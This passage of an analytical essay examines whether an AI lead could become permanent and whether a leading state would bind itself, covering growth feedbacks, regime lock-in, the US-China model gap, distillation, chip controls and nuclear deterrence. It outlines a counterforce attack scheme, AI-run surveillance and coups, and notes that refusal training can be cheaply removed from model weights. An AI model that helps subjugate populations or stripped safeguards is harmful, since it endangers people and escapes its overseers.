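A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also protect the leader. A richer bloc can spend more on chips and data centres, which lets it use more AI and become richer still. If *μ* measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and *λh* measures how strongly the hardware gap tends to close on its own, the lead can widen when *βμ* is greater than *λx*(*λh* + *μ*).

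Sytsma calls the resulting condition a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap grows faster than a follower can close it with the policies realistically open to it. The threshold depends on how strong the feedbacks are rather than on the size of the lead, so even a small lead grows once the feedbacks are strong enough.

Across 4,000 simulations, the gap closed in about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs had a self-reinforcing technology gap. These shares depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is. Sytsma drew *λx* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made a technology lead self-reinforcing in more than 60% of the runs. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for *β* and *ρ* have no empirical precedent.

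The upper limit for *λx* also assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed stays out of the follower's reach. As in Davidson's argument, much depends on how well the leader can stop its technology from spreading.

Sytsma also simulated a late response, in which strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of the cases with one. The model leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose them.

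An important objection is that the model's equations are linear, so catching up gets no easier as the gap grows, whereas in reality a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would turn some of the endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The report also states that a decisive economic advantage is not the same as coercive dominance and may not be permanent. The report is best read as a theory of self-reinforcing leads.

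### Military superiority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". An actor that used it could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. On this definition, a state could have the advantage without using it, and later lose it.

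A later essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, defines the advantage in a way that makes it harder to lose. An actor must be able to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. It must also plausibly have the political will to do so, so a weapon that a government would never use does not count.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons in the late 1940s shows why the definition matters. One commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Even if the first commenter was right, the United States did not use its advantage, and lost it once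 the Soviet Union had its own weapons.

More recent writers connect military superiority to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024, chapter "The Free World Must Prevail") that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a similar position a "strategic monopoly". They accept that such a monopoly is possible in theory, but expect rivals who believe this to sabotage the leading project before it succeeds.

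These arguments assume that a lead in AI quickly becomes a lead in usable weapons, and that those weapons would prevent retaliation. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains that for the second assumption to hold against a nuclear-armed opponent, the attacker would have to leave the opponent's leaders unable or unwilling to order a response, destroy the forces that would carry it out, or protect itself well enough that the response did little harm.

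Intelligence alone may not be enough to make a lead permanent. New weapons need materials, factories and physical tests, and armed forces have to learn to use them. The size of the lead matters too. When Bostrom wrote, many people imagined AI going from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which would leave the first project with no close competitor. The essay argues that systems built like today's would take months or years, so several projects might advance together. In the 2014 discussion, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one actor a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

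Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could provide that speed and turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that the balance between states could survive if technology spreads or defence improves faster than attack.

### Stopping rivals and preserving a regime

A leader with a temporary advantage could try to make it permanent by preventing anyone else from catching up. It might seize or destroy rivals' computing facilities, control the supply of advanced chips, or force other states to accept inspections. It would not need to extend its lead as long as it could detect and stop every serious challenger. The dominating state in the small model made its lead permanent in this way when it cut its erosion rate to zero.

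This argument holds only if the advantage lasts long enough for the leader to act and enforcement keeps working afterwards. The second condition is demanding because computing gets cheaper and methods leak, so the leader might have to watch more and more places over time. If rivals could catch up quickly, a single failure could end the lead. AI could do much of the watching, but the leader would still have to deal with states that resisted.

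A state can also lose its lead from within, if it collapses, splits, or comes under rulers who give up its advantage. Regimes usually depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and on successors who may not share the founders' aims. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took this further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Their argument has three steps:

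- Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed description of a regime's goals or values almost perfectly, where human institutions pass them on imperfectly from one generation to the next.
- AI systems built to pursue those goals could run the institutions. They would not age, and operators could compare them with stored originals to detect any drift.
- If the institutions also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outside force would be likely to overthrow them.

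They conclude that such a regime could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument depends most on its second step, which assumes that developers can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. If they cannot, the regime might preserve something its founders never intended, or lose control altogether. Even with reliable AI, a perfect record of a rule does not settle how to apply it to a situation nobody foresaw. The regime could keep and consult copies of AI systems that understood the original aims, but it would then be trusting their judgement in conditions unlike any they had been tested in.

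Preserving a regime is also different from preserving a lead. A small state might keep the same government for centuries while falling further behind, provided stronger states left it alone, and a leading state might stay ahead even after changing its government completely. Only a state that preserved both its regime and its lead could expect to keep its present rulers' aims and the power to impose them.

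Such a state could also rely on AI to enforce its rules indefinitely. This would substitute for the kind of lock-in that Ikenberry described, because the rules could last without other states' agreement.

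## What could still erode an AI lead?

No lead is permanent if a rival can catch up, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese AI models were only months behind the best American ones. Most measurements of this gap compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest American models are closed and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, so these measurements are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

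### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

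The length of the lag depends on the end date used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October. Counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

Other measurements show longer gaps, especially for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The table adds several results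 from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

| Date | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
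| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

A trend is hard to find in these figures because the methods differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. The same analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. By Raschka's method, however, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

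The gap between states can also differ from the gap between public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A government with access to such a model could be further ahead than public scores suggest. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, which would make the gap smaller than it looks.

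States also need enough computers to run their models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both had equally good models, the United States could run roughly seven times as much AI work as China. But armed forces may be slow to use the AI they have. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. A state with slightly worse models could have the stronger military if it put them to use sooner.

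### How a lead leaks

Advances spread most openly when researchers publish them, as they did with the transformer, the design behind large language models, and with the scaling laws that predict how models improve with more computing power. Any developer with enough chips could then use both.

A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. This is hard to prevent while the leader sells access, because every customer receives outputs. Distillation doesn't work on a model that the leader keeps to itself, but a spy who steals that model's weights gets the finished product without repeating the training. Stolen code and research notes may be more useful in the long run, because they also help the follower build its next model.

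Restricting access to a model may not delay rivals for long. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also highly capable of building complete cyberattacks by itself. The timing does not show whether its developer, Zhipu AI, copied anything or developed these abilities independently.

Staff carry knowledge between companies. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale suspects that this is largely why the leading laboratories have similar capabilities, and expects it to change if governments start treating AI research as a national secret. However, a researcher who moves between two American companies does not narrow the gap between the United States and China.

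Companies in the leading state may also release their models' weights. Anyone in China can download Amazon's Ergo, but Chinese developers gain little from it because China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is already better. Open weights currently spread Chinese advances more than American ones.

Leaks of this kind narrow a gap, but copying alone cannot put a follower in front. The follower also needs an advantage of its own, or the leader has to make a mistake. Pimpale thinks slower AI progress would favour China, which has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres. Diffusion makes overtaking more likely because a follower only a few months behind can take the lead after a modest breakthrough of its own or a failed project in the leading state.

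### Chips and secrecy

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to slow Chinese developers. Chinese companies had partly avoided the restrictions by using chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

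*The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would lengthen its average lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release. Its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the lag would grow from two months to fourteen and average eight.

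Raschka measured the gap two weeks after the rule took effect, too soon to show whether the rule works. The evidence on the earlier controls is also ambiguous. They have not stopped Chinese developers from following closely, since the gap remained a matter of months even though China received far less computing power. But the gap might have closed without the controls.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests another advantage for closed developers, who could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models see less of this feedback, since many people run the models on their own computers.

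Secrecy protects what the leader learns, and Anthropic has become careful about what it discloses. In November 2026, the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

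Safety concerns can push companies the other way. In the same month, OpenAI published data on its models' progress so that companies could agree on shared limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Knowing where a leader stands is much less useful than knowing how it got there, but it can show a follower which goals are reachable.

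### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If better AI speeds up AI research, a follower could fall further behind even while it keeps learning from the leader. The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

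*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

That lower figure fits a different explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it started using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) to train models to reason. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so the company may have received the same one-time gain later. If so, the speed-up came from a technique that spreads between developers, and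 Chinese companies could benefit from it too.

OpenAI's data appear to show an even larger acceleration. In another METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

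This pattern could also be a one-time gain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That is plausible, and there is less than a year of data after the break, too little to rule it out. The measure is also incomplete. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

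It is less clear how far AI can take over the open-ended parts of research. Much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more complex work, as Lorica notes. Pimpale reports that most qualitative assessments of AI in research find deep knowledge but little creativity. If so, AI could speed up research a good deal before it can replace the people who come up with new methods.

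Drawing on METR's assessment, Tom Davidson (2026) reasons in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back. The shortage could still matter later. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

When progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same amount of time behind while the gap in capability grows. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag in early 2026, which equaled 8 points on its capability index. If both sides progressed twice as fast, the same lag would equal 16 points.

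### Would nuclear weapons still protect a rival?

A leader that could not outgrow its rivals might try to stop them by force, and nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani explain that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. As long as that threat deters coercion, a state that falls far behind in AI can survive and keep trying to catch up.

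To remove this protection, an attacker must defeat the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The attacker must destroy the rival's weapons, prevent the order to launch them, or stop them in flight.

Submarines make it very difficult to destroy every weapon. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment. Even if it had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of six submarines, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one survived.

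A single submarine may be enough to preserve a rival's nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy estimates that one could carry as many as 200 warheads. If a missile defence stopped each warhead with 99% reliability, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got through. At 99.9% reliability, the chance would be about 18%. American defences are far less reliable than this. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target.

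James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, similarly argues in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Nobody can test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Lalwani adds that a president would probably doubt an AI system's account of where every Chinese weapon was.

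The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large enough lead could overcome these difficulties. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then deploy sensors and weapons quickly, while a state with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time.

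Pimpale describes how such an attack might work. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their weapons in known places, so a surprise attack would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles launched from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders could assess the situation and order a response. About 100,000 cheap interceptors in space, with thousands more on the ground, would shoot down any surviving missiles that were launched. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare all this.

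Rivals would probably notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise some space weapons as an ordinary project, such as a network of data centres, but admits that spies might expose it. A rival that became suspicious could send its submarines and mobile launchers out on patrol, which would make the attack much harder. Pimpale responds that better AI would let the attacker counter each of the defender's measures faster than the defender could devise new ones. But even a very capable AI would have to wait for the results of physical tests, which limits this speed advantage.

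Preparation would also take too long for the plan to be realistic with today's gap. The attacker would need two to five years to build, and a rival three to seven months behind would have equally good AI long before then. The rival would only need to preserve enough of its own weapons to retaliate, even if it couldn't match the attacker's.

A gap of several years would be more dangerous. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century of advances by 2040. Navies build submarines to serve for decades and could not redesign them that quickly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, which assumes that defenders have time to respond. Fearon's case is therefore convincing while the gap is short, but less convincing if one state's research becomes much faster than everyone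 else's.

A rival's nuclear weapons might stop the leader from conquering it or bombing its data centres, but they would not keep the lead from widening. The leader could still outgrow the rival and stay ahead permanently.

### From a short lag to an erosion rate

A lag of a few months does not mean the lead will soon disappear, because a follower could stay four months behind for fifty years. The recent record contains little information about how fast a lead erodes.

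Suppose the United States led throughout the 31 months that Raschka's data cover, from May 2024 to December 2026. A permanent lead would be certain to produce that record. A lead with an erosion rate of 4% a year, the threshold for self-binding in the small model, would have a 90% chance of producing it, and even one with a rate of 69% a year would have about a 5% chance. The data therefore fit a lead that lasts 25 years on average almost as well as a permanent one, and cannot rule out a lead that usually ends within two years.

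Companies have lost leads more quickly. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI dominated the frontier after its models improved in 2024, and Anthropic overtook it after Anthropic's own progress accelerated in late 2025. The United States kept its place because both companies are American. A state with several strong companies loses its lead only if a foreign rival overtakes all of them, so the rate at which companies lose leads probably overstates how quickly a state would lose its own.

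The rate may also change over time, although the small model assumed it was constant. Leaks and close competition could make it high at first. If the leader was still ahead when AI research began to reinforce the lead, the rate could then fall towards zero.

Suppose the rate is 10% a year for five years and zero afterwards. The state has a 41% chance of losing its lead, but with the payoffs and the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, binding would leave it about 10 worse off. If the rate stayed at 10%, binding would leave it about 32 better off. Most of the value of insurance in the model comes from protection in later years, and a leader that keeps its lead through the first five years does not need that protection. An accurate estimate of how easily rivals can catch up today is therefore not enough to show whether binding is worthwhile as insurance. That also depends heavily on whether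 they can still catch up once the lead starts to widen.

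## Would a state certain of its lead have any reason to bind itself?

A leading state that knows no rival will ever catch up with it would need some reason other than insurance to bind itself. Four of Ikenberry's reasons could still apply: saving on enforcement, legitimacy, economic interdependence and a tradition of the rule of law. Other writers suggest that the state's own citizens might want protection from their rulers, or that a very rich state could afford to be generous.

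### What domination costs

In the small model, the leading state gets 10 a year if it dominates and 7 if it binds itself. Suppose dominating also requires it to spend *c* a year on coercion, which includes monitoring other states, threatening them and punishing resistance. Dominating is then worth 10 − *c* a year, so binding is better only when *c* is above 3. The state's patience does not affect this comparison, because with a permanent lead neither payoff changes over time.

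Much of Ikenberry's 2005 case against an American empire amounts to a claim that *c* was high. He pointed to the lives, money and legitimacy lost through military action, and he saw no public support for running colonies.

AI could reduce several of these problems. Autonomous weapons would put fewer soldiers at risk, which might weaken opposition at home. Automated surveillance would let a few officials watch a large population. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and a state could use the same tools in territory it controlled abroad. Automation would also replace people who might refuse to carry out coercion. Fisher points out in *liberty by design up to speed version* that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders.

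Nuclear weapons could keep some states very dangerous to coerce. But that danger is mainly a reason for the leader to leave those states alone. It is a reason to accept common rules only if the leader still wants something from those states. The leader could also still dominate countries without nuclear weapons.

A permanent lead gives a state more reason to invest in making coercion cheaper, because the savings never end. With a discount factor of 0.95, cutting *c* from 5 to 1 would save a total of 80 over a permanent lead, but only about 28 over a lead with an erosion rate of 10%.

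A state that expects the cost of coercion to fall could lose its reason to bind itself before the cost has fallen very far. Suppose coercion costs 5 a year at first, so that binding is better by 2 a year. If the cost falls by about 3.5% each year, it drops below 3 after roughly 14 years. At that rate, a state that had to choose once and for all would find binding and dominating about equally good, and if the cost fell any faster, it would prefer to dominate. A state that could postpone the choice would do better still by cooperating while coercion was costly and staying free to stop, but that would be restraint rather than self-binding.

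### Would the leader need other states?

A leading state values legitimacy because other states can resist it or refuse to help. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why a decisive strategic advantage might remove most of this concern. Governments can usually hold each other to their word because they deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that breaks a promise can expect to suffer for it later. For a state that had outgrown the rest of the world, the international consequences of breaking its word could become "negligible". Patell and Guest think the state would probably still lose something, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been an admired source of prosperity.

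Even a leading state that wanted foreign support might not have to make concessions for it. Patell and Guest list highly effective influence operations among the things powerful AI might make possible. If those operations worked, the state could use them to manipulate people abroad into supporting it.

The economic motive might last longer. AI and robots could let the leader make at home what it now imports, but until then it would need foreign chip suppliers and raw materials. It could trade for these on terms it remained free to change, but foreign firms would then be reluctant to build specialised factories for it, because it could later dictate the price. A leader that wanted them to invest would have a reason to accept enforceable rules, at least while it needed the factories.

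### Western Europe or East Asia?

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry argues that a wider lead makes it easier for the leading state to lock in rules, partly because weaker states have more reason to want protection. This seems to conflict with his explanation that America formed looser ties in East Asia partly because it was dominant there and had limited needs.

Both ideas can be right, because a state may be able to make a bargain without wanting one. As the gap widens, the leader's promise to limit itself becomes more valuable to other states, but the leader has less use for what they can offer in return. The leader has a reason to bind itself only if they have something that it wants and cannot take.

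| Leading state | What it wants from others | Can it get this by pressure or force? | Self-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Western Europe after 1945 | Open, united and stable democracies | Mostly not | Multilateral, though loose |
| United States in East Asia after 1945 | Less | To a large extent | Mostly bilateral pacts |
| State with a narrow permanent AI lead | Markets, materials and bases | In part | Probably closer to Western Europe |
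| State with a permanent decisive strategic advantage | Possibly very little | Yes, by definition | Probably looser than in East Asia |

The historical contrast is a matter of degree. Ikenberry notes that a treaty between two countries can contain extensive commitments and a treaty among many can be vague. The United States promised to defend Japan and stationed troops there, so it still bound itself in East Asia, though more weakly.

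Ikenberry thought American unipolarity was in some ways extending East Asia's "hub and spoke" pattern to the rest of the world. In this pattern, the leader deals with each country separately and rewards those that cooperate. Singapore, for example, supported the Bush administration's war on terrorism and received a free trade agreement. The administration also sought separate deals with dozens of countries to avoid the constraints of the International Criminal Court. Separate deals suit a dominant state because it can leave any one of them more easily than its partner can.

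He nevertheless expected the United States to keep its multilateral commitments. But a permanent AI lead would remove one of his reasons, the prospect of decline, and might weaken another, interdependence. That would leave tradition as the main obstacle to a hub-and-spoke order.

A leader with overwhelming power could still have reason to bind itself, as the United States did in Western Europe, if it wanted something that coercion would destroy. For instance, it might want other peoples to support it freely, which it could not achieve by installing friendly governments by force. Whether it cared about having free support would depend on its values.

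### Protection from the state's own rulers

The people of a permanently leading state could have reason to fear its power even if no foreign state harmed it. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney sets out republican security theory, which holds that people are safe only if they avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains violence between groups, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this theory to superintelligence in the essay *Bounding Superpowers* (2024).

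Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on that essay in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The controller could be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. In their view, a coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly questions whether the winner of an AI race could remain internally stable.

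The danger also brings back the insurance motive inside the leading state. A party can lose the next election however secure its country's lead is, so it has good reason to limit what the next government can do with AI, even if the same limits apply to it.

As in Ramseyer's theory of courts, this works only if the party expects elections to continue. A government that could use AI to stay in office permanently would no longer need insurance, just like a state with a permanent lead. Parties are therefore more likely to agree on limits before any of them has that power.

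Different dangers would require different limits. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, distinguishes a company that becomes too powerful to regulate from a government that controls its population so well that opposition becomes impossible. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, proposes dividing power over the most advanced AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside parties. That division might restrain a president, but it would not address a company that could resist all of these bodies together.

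Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They are not confident that anything could limit so much power. If nothing could, they suggest, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

Limits that protect citizens need not protect foreigners. A constitution could forbid a government to use AI against its domestic opponents but leave it free to use the same systems abroad. Britain and France both widened the vote at home while ruling empires overseas. But surveillance systems and automated forces built to control other countries could also help someone carry out a coup, so citizens who fear a coup have a reason to oppose building them.

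AI systems might extend the protection to foreigners. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI systems should behave. A system that reliably refused to help subjugate foreigners would limit the leader even if no other state could enforce that limit. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. If the government could order that change by itself, the limit would only be restraint. It would come closer to self-binding if a court or legislature had to consent to the change.

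### Tradition and principle

A tradition of the rule of law could persist even if a state had no material reason left to bind itself. But the American tradition that Ikenberry describes includes a belief that its principles are valid everywhere, which can also justify domination. He warned in 2005 that liberal ideals made the American project in world politics more expansive. *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2017) describes the realist fear that unipolarity gave American idealists a dangerous opening to pursue an agenda that would create disorder. A government convinced of its own values might think that rules protecting other governments mostly protect tyrants.

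The republican tradition in political philosophy gives a dominant state a moral reason to bind itself even if it treats other states well. In this tradition, people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A benevolent dominant state would therefore still wrong weaker states unless it gave up the power to interfere with them at will. A state that accepted this principle would have a reason to bind itself however long its lead lasted, but a permanent lead would not make it more likely to accept the principle.

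A more self-interested argument is that unchecked power leads to bad decisions. The Ideas Letter's *Is the United States in Decline?* argues that a more even distribution of power would benefit the United States by forcing it to give up "counterproductive unilateralism and liberal hubris". A permanent leader would have no rivals to correct it, but rules that obliged it to consult other states might partly make up for their absence. However, an overconfident government, which would benefit most from such rules, is also the least likely to think it needs them.

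### Would great wealth make self-binding cheap?

Very rapid growth could let a state be generous with little sacrifice. Giving $10,000 a year to each of the roughly 8 billion people outside the United States would cost about $80 trillion, more than twice what the American economy now produces. If American output grew a hundredfold, the same gift would take less than 3% of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, though they also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

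In the small model, a permanent leader does better by binding itself than by dominating whenever binding costs less than coercion. Binding originally cost 3 a year. If great wealth reduced this to 0.1, the leader would prefer to bind itself even if coercion cost only 0.2. AI could make self-binding more attractive by making the leader richer, but it could also make it less attractive by making coercion cheaper. The result would depend on which cost ended up lower.

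However, a leader that can stop giving at any time is only exercising restraint. A leader that does not fear decline and needs nothing from the recipients gains nothing strategically by giving up the option to stop. If it is sure that it will always want to continue, a commitment would do it no harm but is unnecessary. If it is unsure, it has a reason to keep that option.

Greater wealth would also do little to reduce what the leader gives up by sharing power. Material goods can become plentiful for everyone, but one state can gain relative power only if another loses it. A rule that gave other states an equal vote, or the means to defend themselves, would reduce the leader's control no matter how rich it became. Similarly, if the leader in Davidson's example gave up a third of its claim to the sun's energy, it would lose a third of its future resources, however plentiful ordinary goods had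 become.

Wealth could even make promises easier to break. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after enormous economic growth. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion that it would forfeit if it broke an agreement. It would risk about 3% of its current annual output, but only about 0.03% of an output a hundred times larger.

A state with a permanent lead might still treat other states well out of principle or habit, or because it would lose little by doing so. But it would have little strategic reason to accept limits that other states could enforce, unless it needed something from them that it could not take. Those states' safety would then depend largely on the leading state's domestic politics, in which they would have no vote.

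## Would rivals wait for, or believe, a promise of restraint?

A state with a permanent AI lead could ignore most threats from abroad, but no state has such a lead yet. Rivals can still harm a state that is only approaching one, so that state might accept limits on its future power to keep them from attacking. It would then have a strategic reason to bind itself, even if it never expected to decline. The strength of that reason depends on whether the threat is serious and whether rivals would believe a promise from a state that might soon be able to ignore them.

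### Why a declining state might attack early

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later, and nobody can hold it to the terms it offers today. Its rival may therefore choose a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to stop it from becoming stronger.

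This argument holds even if neither state is greedy and both know exactly how strong they are and what the other wants. Even if the declining state does not expect an invasion, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words.

Fearon illustrates this with the crisis of 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but Fearon thinks the offer would not have been worth making, because a stronger Russia could have broken the promise and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. He claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

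In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. A numerical example based on his model shows why. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year. Both use the small model's discount factor of 0.95, so all years together are worth 20. Today the rival has a 50% chance of winning a war. Next year the leader will gain an advantage that permanently cuts this chance to 10%. War destroys 20% of the value, and the winner keeps the rest.

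If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the leader could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting, so it will accept no less, and the rival keeps at most 0.28 a year. Over the remaining 19 years that comes to about 5.3, for a total of 6.3, so the rival does better by attacking now.

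| Case | Rival attacks now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
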